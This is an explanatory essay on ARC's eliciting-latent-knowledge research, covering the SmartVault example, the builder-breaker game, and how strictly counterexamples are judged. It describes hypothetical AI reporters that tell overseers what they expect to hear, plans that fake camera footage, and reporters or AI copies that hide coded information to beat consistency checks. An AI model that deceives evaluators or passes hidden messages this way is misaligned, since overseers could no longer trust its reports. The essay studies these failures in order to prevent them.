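# Must a counterexample to a proposal for eliciting latent knowledge be realistic?

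## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge and the game used to study it

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about the world when people cannot check the answer. Latent knowledge is what a trained model has inferred but does not show in its ordinary outputs. To forecast a video correctly, for instance, a model may have to infer that a thief will tamper with the camera, even though the forecast video shows nothing wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) posed the problem in this form for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded.

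ARC works on the problem mostly on paper. One person proposes a training method, and another looks for a case in which the method would produce a system that gives false answers. ARC drops the method if there is a single such case, even if training would hardly ever lead to it. People disagree about whether this is a sensible way to judge a safety method, and their dispute is hard to follow without the example that ARC built its work around.

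### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. Its many sensors and moving machines can work together in ways too complicated for the owner to follow. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot run the machinery, so an AI system runs it.

The central part of the system is the predictor, a model trained to forecast what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries out a given sequence of actions, based on what the camera has shown so far. People judge whether some of the forecast videos look good. Another model learns to imitate these judgments, and a search procedure goes through many action sequences and picks one whose forecast video scores well.

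This procedure scores sequences of actions only by the footage, without checking the diamond itself. A sequence that stops a thief gets a good score, but so does one that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or puts a false picture in front of the lens. If faking the footage is easier than defending the diamond, a strong enough search may find a sequence that does so, even if nobody designed the system to deceive.

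More cameras would help somewhat, but a sufficiently sophisticated plan might get around them too, and the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to protect it. Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on more cameras and would rather ask the system what is going on. The predictor forecast the footage correctly, and to do that after a swap or a hack, it must have represented the swap or the hack somewhere in its computation. They say it "knows" in this loose sense.

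So they add a component called the reporter and train it to answer questions using the predictor's internal computation. If the owner asks "Is the diamond in the room?" and the reporter truthfully answers "no", the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three authors, wrote in the comments on ARC's post announcing the work that the theft may work in a way humans can't comprehend, as long as they can understand that the diamond is gone.

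### Two reporters with the same training record

ARC's baseline proposal takes the obvious approach of training the reporter on easy questions first. People can answer reliably when a weak AI runs the vault, because the video and the list of actions make clear everything that happens, but they cannot do so for plans they do not understand. The weak AI may occasionally tamper with a sensor, provided it is clumsy enough for people to notice. People label these cases, the reporter learns to match the labels, and the developers hope that it will keep answering honestly when the plans get harder.

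That hope has some basis, because the predictor already contains a picture of the situation, and the most natural way to answer questions may be to put that picture into words. A reporter that does this is called a direct translator. But another kind of reporter, the human simulator, would do just as well in training. It takes the footage and the actions, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

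Suppose someone asks both reporters whether the diamond is in the room.

| Situation | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody touches the diamond | Diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief carries it off in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Training: a thief takes it after clumsily covering the lens | Obvious tampering | No | No |
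| Later: a complicated plan swaps it for a convincing fake | Diamond on its pedestal | No | Yes |

In the training cases a person watching would be right, so a reporter that tells the truth and one that predicts the person's belief give the same answers. Their answers differ only on the swap, and the developers cannot add a correctly labelled swap to this training set because the labellers would see a diamond and write "yes". If a swap slipped in by accident, training would reward the human simulator for copying the labellers' mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside and assume perfect labels, but even then the two reporters score equally well in training.

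Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized this tie as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, a model learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer that all happen to be right. Later the model is given code with faults too subtle for the engineer to catch. It may have learned to predict whether code is correct or what the engineer would say, and both are optimal on the training data.

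The theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training method is indifferent between equally capable systems, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and they follow a pattern that a model can learn, every robustly capable system is a simulator. Friedl and colleagues thus show that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty. They do not estimate how often training would go wrong, and real training procedures are not indifferent between equally capable systems.

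Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which measures the error in the model's outputs, adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower that error, and repeats this many times. Even when two reporters have the same error, training may be more likely to find one than the other. This tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well is called inductive bias.

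One well-studied inductive bias favours simplicity. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026), which restates the two reporters for today's language models, cites experiments in which networks fitted simpler functions earlier in training. A developer might therefore hope that honesty is the simplest way to fit feedback that is nearly always right. Harris and colleagues think this can work for some errors in the feedback but probably not for systematic ones. If human raters tend to reward agreement, then "agree with the user" is a simple rule that lowers training error a good deal, and the network is likely to learn it.

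The SmartVault labels contain no such error, so the question is whether translating the predictor's representation of the vault is simpler than simulating a person. That depends on the predictor's internal structure, which nobody knows in advance.

### The builder and the breaker

ARC deals with this ignorance by making up predictors and working out what would happen. A test case consists of a made-up predictor and an account of how the human reasons. The report's standard test case uses Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first, and each value of a variable has a probability given the values of the variables that point to it. Once some values are known, such as the first part of a video and the actions taken, one can calculate probabilities for the rest, including what the video will show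 next.

Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game between a builder, who proposes methods, and a breaker, who describes how they fail. With the baseline proposal, a round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a training method: train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker proposes a test case. Here the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, but with different ones. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human's has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack".
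3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in this case. This is the direct translator, which goes through the predictor's points in space, finds the diamond and sets the human's variable to match.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. This is the human simulator, which copies over only the video and the actions and then calculates everything else in the human's net.
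5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. The builder can demand more detail and look for an inconsistency, or can argue that training would find the good reporter after all.

The test case and the bad reporter form a counterexample. If the builder wins the argument in step 5, the breaker needs another counterexample, and if the breaker wins, the builder needs a new method. The baseline fails because its two reporters have the same error in training and ARC had no argument that gradient descent would avoid the bad one.

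The two nets in step 2 have an ontology mismatch, meaning that the predictor describes the world in concepts that do not match human ones. This mismatch is mild because a short rule converts points in space into the diamond's location. ARC worries more about messy mismatches, where the predictor's concepts are neither finer nor coarser than ours and have no short explanation in our terms. Christiano and colleagues also expect a real predictor to be messier than a single Bayes net, but to do something similar among other things. They would find it strange if a method worked for that messier predictor and failed for one that was just a Bayes net.

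Later rounds show how the game makes progress. The builder next proposes having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool other people. The operator knows what they did, so they write the labels, and a reporter that imitates an ordinary onlooker now gets some training questions wrong. The breaker responds with a better imitator. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploited one of them. A reporter that checks for all hundred will still match the operator's labels, but it will miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

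The builder could reply that AI assistants should teach people about the transistors, and about everything else the predictor has picked up. But ARC wants a method to be competitive, which means that it needs little more computation than training the same model without the safety method. Otherwise somebody will have a strong incentive to run the more dangerous version, which needs less. The breaker can therefore object that the teaching would take too much computation. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They suggest that training a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does might well take far more computation than training a more powerful AlphaFold that only predicts. They do not prove this, and they accept that a builder could give a good argument against it, but the counterexample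 stands until someone does.

The breaker's counterexample must show a clear failure, in which the model understands the question but gives a plainly wrong answer despite knowing the right one. In 2022 ARC opened the game to outsiders, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. The announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, lists the features that had defeated earlier methods. ARC asked entrants either to handle all of them or to argue that some are impossible or inconsistent with one another. The announcement says such failures "may or may not come up in practice", but ARC still wanted a method without known counterexamples.

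### Three standards for a counterexample

The disagreement is about that concession. Suppose someone describes a predictor for which a method would produce a lying reporter, but training is very unlikely to produce such a predictor. Should we reject the method?

Under the strict standard, a single failure is enough to rule out a proposal, however unlikely the test case, unless someone has shown that the case is inconsistent or impossible. The breaker, the player who looks for counterexamples, has to tell a coherent story but doesn't need evidence of how often it would come true.

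Under the likelihood standard, a counterexample is grounds for rejecting a proposal only if gradient descent would plausibly produce the predictor and reporter it describes. Inductive bias and experiments on trained networks then matter a great deal, because a hypothetical human simulator is little reason to reject a proposal if training reliably finds the direct translator.

An intermediate standard allows some unlikely counterexamples and excludes others for a stated reason, such as that the case contradicts something well established about how networks learn. The difficulty is finding a reason that doesn't just exclude whichever counterexamples a builder finds inconvenient.

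Step 5 of ARC's written rule lets the builder reject implausible scenarios, so a method doesn't have to work for every conceivable predictor. But "plausible" can mean either that nobody has found a contradiction in the scenario or that the scenario has a fair chance of happening. Much of the disagreement is between people who read the word in these two ways.

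## What ARC's rule admits as a counterexample and what it leaves out

Christiano and colleagues expect real predictors to be messier than a Bayes net, so they ask whether their test case is "oversimplified and unrealistic". They answer that the case "isn't logically inconsistent or physically impossible", so the training method must not fail if the predictor happens to work this way, "regardless of how likely that is". This is the closest they come to a written rule on which cases count.

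Taken alone, that is the strict standard. It matches ARC's stated goal of a training method that makes an AI disclose its knowledge "no matter how SGD shapes its mind internally". SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the usual form of gradient descent, and it estimates the error from a small random batch of examples at each step.

ARC also justifies this test case by saying that Bayes nets seem a plausible way to think about some parts of the world some of the time. A reader can therefore accept the case without accepting ARC's rule, which makes a difference only for stranger cases.

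In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues say that they are more open to "weird" counterexamples, "which seem plausible but unlikely", than Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI who described a similar way of working in 2015. A scenario can therefore be both plausible and unlikely, as they use the words. So a builder who argues in step 5 of the game that a scenario is implausible has to show more than that it would rarely happen.

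In the comments on ARC's announcement, a reader asked why anyone should model human reasoning as a Bayes net. One of the three authors replied that people don't reason this way, but that we wouldn't want our methods to fail in a world where they did, so the builder "can't invoke unrealism to dismiss the counterexample".

The builder can still object that a test case is too simple, provided it leaves out something important. Christiano and colleagues call it "completely valid" to name an important property of human learning that a Bayes net lacks and to demand a test case that includes it. For example, a builder might design a method that relies on people's ability to run experiments. The breaker would then have to describe people who run experiments and a reporter that still fools them.

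If neither side can prove its point, the breaker wins. For example, the breaker could claim that teaching people what the predictor knows would take too much computation. The builder could ask whether people might learn a particular fact by running a particular experiment, and the breaker could answer "no" every time. Christiano and colleagues see no clear way for the builder to find a contradiction in those answers. They admit that the claim only "superficially looks plausible", but in their game a scenario counts as plausible until someone proves that it isn't.

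### When a model counts as knowing better

It is easy to describe an AI system that gives a false answer. It may have misunderstood the question, or it may simply be wrong about the world. Neither would be a failure to elicit latent knowledge, so Christiano and colleagues require the breaker to argue for three things:

- **The model understands the question.** It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies the terms.
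- **Its answer is unambiguously wrong.** The question should be about something concrete that people easily understand, and the situation should be a central example of its kind. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with it is a central example of undetectable robbery. Replacing its atoms one by one over many years is not.
- **It knows that the answer is wrong.** The clearest sign is a model that correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event happened.

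ARC has no formal definition of knowledge. Instead, it gives the breaker a longer checklist and treats a case that clearly meets every item as strong evidence against a method. Suppose the question is whether a diamond is in the room. The diamond's location must have effects that people can observe and roughly understand, and it must matter for the model's original training task. Some feature of the model's computation must reliably track the location, and the model must make better forecasts because of this. The same feature must also help the model in the particular case where it gives the bad answer. If a model forecasts the footage well because part of its computation tracks the theft, but still answers that the diamond is safe, it is hard to argue that the model didn't know about the theft.

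The builder may still argue that the model didn't really know. A case could meet the whole checklist and leave people feeling the same way, and then "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". Christiano and colleagues aren't much troubled by this, because the methods they have looked at fail so plainly that nobody needs to argue over the word "know".

These conditions exclude many cases, but none for being unlikely. Christiano and colleagues imagine tiny machines that control the neurons of a man called Bob. In one case, Alice asks Bob to pick a number between 1 and 10, and the machines make him say "7". The reporter may attribute this to chance, because people have no better account of why someone picks 7. In another, Alice asks for the capital of France. The machines have replaced the part of Bob's brain that remembers such things, and they work out "Paris" for him. A reporter that says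 Bob knew the answer because he learned it in school is plainly wrong. The breaker can use only the Paris case as a counterexample, even though both cases are extremely improbable.

ARC would not accept a counterexample about miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease. An AI might know that viruses cause flu while its overseers believe in miasma, but the overseers' idea is too vague for anyone to say which answers about it are clearly false.

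### The banana reporter and other exclusions

Likelihood does matter when the breaker chooses the bad reporter. For example, a reporter could "answer correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case say 'banana'". The example dates from December 2021, when no training data could come from 2022, so this reporter would have made no more errors in training than an honest one. Such a reporter is possible, but a breaker who could use it would have a counterexample to almost any method that learns from examples.

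Christiano and colleagues exclude such reporters because they think realistic regularization would eliminate them. Regularization means adding something to training that favours some solutions over others, such as a penalty on complexity or a rule for stopping early. They say that without either regularization or some hypothesis about what gradient descent tends to learn, there would be no hope of a reporter that answers new questions correctly. So they dismiss the banana reporter because of inductive bias, as someone who held the likelihood standard would.

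The words "regardless of how likely that is" therefore apply to the predictor and the human, which make up the test case, but not to the reporter. The reporter must be one that the proposed training could realistically pick. ARC's prize contest rules describe a general strategy for finding such a reporter, which is to imagine a model that chooses its answers to minimize exactly the quantity that the training minimizes. An entrant could reply that this "isn't a realistic thing for the model to learn", for instance because regularization would work against it.

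The reporter also has to run on a real computer. Against the proposal with the trusted operator, the breaker's first idea was a reporter that reasons perfectly within the human's Bayes net and so catches anything an operator could think of. No computer could do this, because if the operator had encrypted a message, for example, working out the text could take exponentially long. Christiano and colleagues therefore used a reporter that reasons as well as it can. This was enough, because whenever that reporter missed the operator's trick, the predictor had missed it too, and the direct translator would also get the answer wrong.

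ARC sets aside mistakes in the training labels for a different reason. These mistakes are realistic, since people who label a great many videos will get some wrong, and such errors favour the human simulator. Some writers, including Yudkowsky, have seen this as the main obstacle.

Christiano and colleagues think labeling errors are the more manageable problem. Developers could penalize an answer only when a person is confident it is wrong, and could train another AI to point out why the person might be mistaken. They could also look for the few labels that influence the reporter unusually strongly, and recheck or discard them. To Christiano and colleagues, even a billion error-free labels seem achievable with enough care. And a method that reliably produced an honest reporter from perfect labels would probably still work with a few wrong ones. If 10,000 examples were enough to train the honest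 reporter, the method could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. They want to know first whether perfect labels would be enough.

They also postpone learned optimizers, which are trained models that run a search or learning process of their own. A predictor might identify the kinds of objects in the vault and train a small model inside itself to simulate them faster. The small model could have latent knowledge too, and eliciting it would pose the same problem again. Christiano and colleagues admit that learned optimizers might be most of the difficulty. They can't say whether the mismatch between human and machine concepts, which they chose to study first, makes up 50% or 5% of what remains. They started with the mismatch because a solution for learned optimizers would probably have to build on a solution for this simpler case. They leave the most exotic case, in which the predictor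 designs and runs an entirely new kind of AI, to "future people (and AI)".

For now, ARC sets aside mistaken labels, which are nearly certain to occur, and a possibility that may be the hardest part of the problem, yet it allows counterexamples that use a predictor nobody expects to see. One can defend this as an order in which to work on the problems, but it doesn't follow from the rule about possible test cases.

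### How ARC judged the prize contest

In the prize contest in early 2022, ARC had to apply its rule to other people's ideas. A method only had to get past the published counterexamples, so that the breaker would have to specify something new about the test case. If several people sent in a similar idea, ARC could post a counterexample to it in the comments, and later entries had to deal with that one as well.

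ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first round drew 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000. Its *ELK prize results* reports a final count of 197 proposals, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. No prize reached the $50,000 maximum. ARC was pleasantly surprised by the number and quality of the entries, but it had already considered most of the approaches.

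ARC published counterexamples to all the main families of proposals. Whether an entry won a prize or only an honorable mention depended on how much the breaker had to assume to defeat it. One example is the most popular idea, which was to train a reporter whose answers would be useful to another AI, for instance in guessing the predictor's internal state. Its proponents hoped that honest answers would carry more useful information about what is happening in the vault than a human simulator's answers would.

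A dishonest reporter can get around this by hiding information in its wording. It could phrase the same answer in different ways, each standing for something the other AI needs to know. The Alignment Research Center thought a reporter could practically always do this, so it gave only honorable mentions to proposals that the trick would defeat.

Other entrants anticipated the trick, so they stripped the answers down to their bare content and checked them for consistency with one another. To defeat these versions, ARC had to suppose that the reporter could hide information in its choice among all the possible worlds that fit what people can see. For instance, it might encode information in made-up answers about the dark side of the moon. ARC conceded that it "may not be possible to do this in a tractable way", but it could imagine cases where it was possible and used those as its counterexamples.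 It called this a "substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world" and awarded these entrants prizes.

ARC thus distinguishes between more and less far-fetched counterexamples, and it paid prizes for proposals that forced it to use more far-fetched ones. But it still counted those proposals as broken.

Another group of entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter could see it, keeping enough information to answer questions truthfully but not enough to work out what a person watching the video would believe. ARC replied that the compressor might simulate the person and store only that person's beliefs. The most obvious way to do this would be to go through every possible world, and ARC wrote that it was "not clear whether this counterexample is actually computationally feasible". Christiano and colleagues had dropped the reporter that reasons perfectly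 because they knew nobody could run it, but ARC let this counterexample stand because nobody knew whether the compressor could be run.

Sometimes it was hard to say whether a counterexample was new. Several entrants proposed limiting how much of the predictor's computation the reporter could look at. Some of their methods failed for reasons that had "identical structure" to a published counterexample without being technically the same. ARC found it "a little bit ambiguous" whether such entries deserved a prize, but most of them had other ingredients that required a more complex counterexample. ARC admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest.

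One entrant disputed such a judgment in the comments on the results. He had proposed a model that starts from a question and its answer and generates the predictor's internal state, and he argued that hiding information in answers would only worsen this model's score. ARC replied that it might have misunderstood him. After some discussion, it agreed that his idea looked more promising than the ones defeated by hiding information, and it sketched a different counterexample, which it said was not yet a formal description. The sketch falls far short of proving the method wrong, but Christiano and colleagues allow such informality as long as someone could fill in the details on request, much as mathematicians leave steps out of a proof.

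### Hints between copies of the AI

The most revealing ruling came in a discussion of a method that ARC had considered in its own report, which compares a reporter's answers across many different inputs. A human simulator deals with each video separately, so its answers may be inconsistent. It might report tampering in one video and deny it in a nearly identical one where the signs are harder to see. To avoid getting caught, a dishonest reporter would have to keep its answers consistent without knowing which other inputs the developers would compare. The check therefore depends on the reporter being unable to coordinate its answers across inputs.

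A reader objected in the comments that the copies of an AI being compared might find a way to communicate. An AI much smarter than people could work out that it was one of these copies and shape its outputs to leave hints for the others in the environment. The reader argued that if ARC was serious about the worst case, it had to assume that the AI could do this however carefully people isolated it.

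Christiano agreed that this was an important family of counterexamples, that ARC's report hadn't really addressed it, and that in the worst case it applied to every proposal in the document. But he did not ask contestants to deal with it. If it was the only counterexample ARC could find to an entry, he wrote, "we'd definitely give a $50k prize", which was ARC's highest prize.

He gave several reasons. A lot depended on learned optimizers, a topic ARC had postponed. Developers could also train each copy to give a high probability to answers that match the other copies' answers, instead of training it to score well in the consistency game. And if this were the only difficulty left, he thought other dangers from the same kind of AI would be more pressing, since such an AI could do harm much more directly.

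The reader had anticipated the appeal to learned optimizers and argued that even fairly simple, old algorithms sometimes find such tricks without any inner search for clever plans. Christiano replied that in that case the developers would face only gradient descent, a fairly weak adversary. They might even defeat the trick with homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to work on data without decrypting it. If the overhead were only about 1,000%, they could encrypt every example used to train the reporter. He wouldn't bet on it without a lot more thought, and he accepted that in the worst case even this version was "still bad news".

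He wrote that deciding which counterexamples to work on first was "a complicated aesthetic judgment". He conceded that it wasn't obvious how to define the problem to exclude this counterexample without also excluding other difficulties ARC wanted to solve, but he was willing to bet on his judgment anyway.

ARC gave prizes to some contest entries but still counted them as broken, because a reporter might pass coded information to another AI through made-up answers about the moon. Yet it excused every entrant from addressing the possibility that copies of an AI might pass hints through the environment. That exemption may well be a good bet, but it isn't an application of the rule, since both stories involve hidden messages and neither has been shown to be impossible. Christiano's reasons for treating them differently concern which problem to solve first and what developers could do about it.

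In practice, the breaker may assume any predictor that nobody has shown to be impossible. But the breaker must pair it with a reporter that training could realistically produce, show a plain lie, and stay within the part of the problem that ARC is working on at the time. A method that no such counterexample defeats would still have to handle mistaken labels, learned optimizers and copies that leave hints.

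ARC plans to return to those, but not to the banana reporter, which it dismissed because training wouldn't find it. Gradient descent also produces the predictor, so a builder whose proposal fails because of a very unlikely predictor can fairly ask why ARC doesn't dismiss that predictor for the same reason. The best answer in Christiano and colleagues is that we know too little to rule it out. When they look inside large language models, they see some computations they recognize and many they don't. They find it plausible that such models mostly use familiar concepts, but they don't think anyone knows enough to be confident of it. That is a good reason to be cautious about ruling predictors out, but it doesn't show that every predictor nobody has ruled out should count equally against a method.

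## How the verdict on one proposal changes with the standard

The choice of standard can decide whether a proposal survives, and a simple numerical example can illustrate this. Training on correct answers alone doesn't favor the direct translator over the human simulator, so a natural repair is to train for something else as well. One option that Christiano and colleagues consider is to penalize complexity. Training then minimizes the reporter's errors plus a penalty that grows with its complexity, so it should produce whichever of the two reporters is simpler.

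Their sample code squares all the reporter's parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), adds up the squares and multiplies the total by 0.1. This is one possible measure of complexity, and they leave the choice open because they think the same counterexample defeats essentially all such measures.

There is good reason to expect the honest reporter, the direct translator, to be simpler than the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world, including how each concept bears on the others. Because the predictor has already done the reasoning, the translator needs only definitions, such as which parts of the predictor's computation correspond to "diamond". A builder can widen the gap by training a separate reporter for one kind of question, such as which places contain diamonds. That translator needs only a few definitions, but a simulator still needs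 most of the human model, since what people believe about the diamond depends on what they believe about cameras and thieves.

### When translation costs more than simulation

H is the complexity of the human simulator, and T is the complexity of the direct translator. The penalty favours honesty when T is less than H. In the breaker's counterexample, H depends only on the human's model, so it stays the same however large the predictor gets. T depends on how much the predictor's concepts differ from ours, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper limit to it. Their example is a reporter that has to say how many people are in a room, using a predictor that represents the room as low-level physics.

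The numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose the human simulator takes 100 million parameters, and each layer of physics between our concepts and the predictor's adds 30 million to the translator.

| The predictor represents the room as | Layers | T (millions) | H (millions) | Smaller penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid bodies | 1 | 30 | 100 | Direct translator |
| Molecules | 2 | 60 | 100 | Direct translator |
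| Atoms | 3 | 90 | 100 | Direct translator |
| Fields | 4 | 120 | 100 | Human simulator |

With n layers, T is 30n, so the two quantities are equal when n = 100/30, or about 3.3. The method works for a predictor that models the world down to atoms but fails for one that continues down to fields, even though the training questions and labels are the same.

The crossing point depends heavily on the assumptions. If the reporter answered only one narrow kind of question and each layer added 3 million parameters, translation would stay below H for 33 layers, far more than this example has. But H may also be smaller. A predictor that forecasts videos of people already contains a model of people, and the reporter could reuse it. If that cut H to 50 million, the penalty would fail at molecules. Christiano and colleagues think such reuse is almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and reporter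 together. They leave it out of their counterexamples because a reporter that couldn't reuse the predictor's model of people could still build its own.

H might also grow with the predictor. In the contest announcement, ARC defines the human's net as everything people understand after AI assistants have helped them as much as the computing budget allows. A larger predictor would normally come with a larger budget, so people would be better informed and simulating them would take more parameters. To address this, the announcement stipulates that the predictor's net is more complex than the human's and that the gap "can be arbitrarily large".

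The builder has to show that the translator is simple compared with a model of a person. Showing that it is simple compared with the predictor wouldn't be enough. If the translator were always a thousandth as complex as the predictor, T would still pass 100 million once the predictor had more than 100 billion parameters.

Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example "isn't particularly realistic" and that nobody could scale it up forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. Elsewhere they say they don't expect deep physical mismatches to be common, and that suitable regularization would probably pick out the right translation fairly easily if one did occur. So they show this penalty failing in a kind of case where they expect some penalty to work.

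They reply that other mismatches could also make translation complex, and that existing networks already look complicated enough inside to make this plausible. This reply is stronger than the physics example because it concerns networks that people train. But they don't estimate T or H for any network, and a network that is complicated in most respects can still have one simple feature that tracks the diamond.

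### Three verdicts on the complexity penalty

The proposal fails under the strict standard because the breaker needs only one consistent case in which T is greater than H. The finite complexity of the physical world doesn't rule out such a case, since T can exceed H without being infinite. The builder would have to show that T can never exceed H, and there is no obvious connection between the two.

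Under the likelihood standard, the verdict depends on how T is distributed across the predictors that gradient descent would produce, which nobody has measured. If T were below H in nearly every trained network, the predictor that reasons in fields would be too rare to count against the proposal. If T were above H in a large share of them, the proposal would fail by this standard too. Measurements on today's networks wouldn't settle the question for later ones, because Christiano and colleagues think models may become harder to understand as they reach and surpass human abilities.

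They also expect messiness to change when a method breaks down. As a caricature, they imagine a method that works for Bayes nets with up to a billion parameters. It might work for a realistic AI with up to a trillion, because most of the AI's parameters wouldn't belong to a single model of the world. Under the strict standard, this only postpones the failure, but under the likelihood standard, a thousandfold difference could decide whether the method is worth using.

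An intermediate standard could accept the proposal conditionally. With the invented numbers, the developers would state that the penalty selects an honest reporter for any predictor whose translation takes fewer than 100 million parameters. The stated risk is then a predictor whose translation takes at least that many. This condition is hard to check, because the most direct way to find T is to find the direct translator, and anyone who had that wouldn't need the penalty. The bound on T would have to come from a general argument about how trained networks represent the things people care about.

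### Penalizing computation time

A builder could penalize slow reporters instead of complex ones. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to do inference in the human's whole net, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor's net has 10 trillion nodes, almost any question may involve very many of them, and even quick steps then add up to a long running time. At first sight, this penalty fails in the same way, with running times in place of H and T.

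The simulator's running time isn't fixed, however. Christiano and colleagues point out that exact inference in the human's net is implausible, so the simulator does the best inference it can, and it may need more and more computation to keep up with a better predictor. The translator reuses the predictor's computation, so its advantage may grow as the predictor improves.

The breaker replies that the training questions may never be hard enough for this to matter. Problems like code-breaking don't help, because neither reporter can solve them. The builder needs questions that people can label and the predictor can answer, but that a simulator can answer only slowly. Translation must also save more time than any other change to the simulator would.

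Christiano and colleagues write that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than their earlier ones, and they can't rule out a clever dataset that would defeat it. ARC allowed for the same possibility in its contest. It told entrants to assume that a human questioner couldn't think of such hard questions, but said that an entrant might invent a trick for generating them.

Under the strict standard, the time penalty still fails until someone describes such a dataset. But developers now have partial control over what is missing, since they choose the training questions, though not how the predictor represents the world. An intermediate standard could base its condition on those questions.

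Another version also penalizes the reporter for any of the predictor's computation it relies on. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has determined that the theft occurs. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has determined whether the camera will show any clue, which takes more computation.

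The breaker responds with a more careful robber, who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is still undecided. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it can tell either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, training may produce a reporter that uses it. The breaker still has to assume a predictor so large that every further step takes a lot of computation, but the predictor's concepts can be ordinary. The realism objection that weakens the physics example therefore applies much less to this one.

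### Penalizing reporters that fit many predictors

The direct translator is specific to one predictor. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the 38th and 187th nodes of the predictor's net are equal, but that check would be meaningless in another net. The human simulator only has to find the actions and the video, so it would work with many predictors. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing reporters for working with many predictors, as well as for complexity. Nobody can count the predictors, so their algorithm searches for a simpler predictor that would still give plausible answers through the same reporter. The penalty is larger if the predictor it finds is simpler.

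A bad reporter can get around this if it contains a description of one particular predictor. Before each answer, it randomly spot-checks the description against the predictor it is attached to, which takes very little time. It simulates a person if the two match and gives nonsense answers otherwise, so it works with exactly one predictor.

The bad reporter does have to store a description of the predictor. If the shortest such description has complexity P, the bad reporter's complexity is about H + P, and the penalty selects the honest reporter when T is less than that. In the invented example, the predictor that reasons in fields has a T of 120 million and an H of 100 million. The penalty would now select the honest reporter unless the predictor's description took fewer than 20 million parameters. The breaker therefore needs a predictor that is huge but simple to describe. Low-level physics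 could provide one, because the same few laws apply to every atom.

In this simple accounting, every predictor with T greater than H + P also has T greater than H. The new penalty therefore fails in no more cases than the plain complexity penalty, and possibly in far fewer. That is progress under the likelihood standard, but both penalties get the same verdict under the strict standard.

Whether the remaining cases are possible is debatable. A predictor of real videos has to represent the world's initial state as well as its laws. That includes everything it knows about human psychology, which can't be simple. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this complexity rescues the penalty, because a human simulator captures the human part of the predictor just as well as a translator does. Any advantage for the translator would have to come from the rest of the predictor. They say the question "isn't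 completely settled".

A builder could also argue that if the predictor is simple, the translator should be simple. Suppose the predictor represents everything as quarks. Instead of storing the exact arrangement of quarks that makes a diamond, the reporter could store a few facts, such as that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly, and search for an arrangement that fits. This would reduce T exactly when P is small. But the search might settle on whatever a person would take for a diamond, which brings back the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether there is a simple way to prevent this.

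To strengthen the penalty, two contest entries extended it to any reporter that could easily be modified to work with many predictors. The extended penalty would apply to a human simulator with a removable check. The Alignment Research Center replied that the reporter could be obfuscated, meaning its program is so scrambled that adapting it would be as hard as building a human simulator from scratch. The penalty would favor such scrambling, but the likelihood standard also requires evidence that gradient descent could find it.

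### A counterexample in the Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues describe a world that runs on John Conway's Game of Life to show that their arguments still hold when someone fills in the details. The world is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with three live neighbours comes alive, and all other cells are dead at the next step.

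The predictor uses these rules. It starts with a probability for each possible history of the grid, discards the histories that conflict with its observations, and forecasts from the rest. People in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and they explain these counts with a short list of objects. For instance, a type D object has size 5 and moves diagonally, while a type E object has size 13 and moves along a row or column. People call a confusing, changing region "Active" and expect it to emit a D on 2% of steps and an E on 0.1%.

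Suppose someone asks how likely an E is to be at a certain place and time. The direct translator has stored the exact pattern of cells that makes up an E and adds up the probabilities of all the histories with that pattern in that place. The human simulator works out which counts people would see, then reasons about objects as they would.

If an object has twice as many cells, the translator has to store a pattern twice as large. The simulator has to store how objects behave, and Christiano and colleagues expect the complexity of that behavior to grow more slowly than the number of cells. For large enough objects, T could therefore exceed H. Running time behaves similarly, because the translator has to check every cell of a pattern, while Christiano and colleagues assume that people's observations become coarser as objects get larger. The predictor's laws fit in three short rules, so this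 is also the kind of world the breaker needs to counter the penalty on reporters that fit many predictors.

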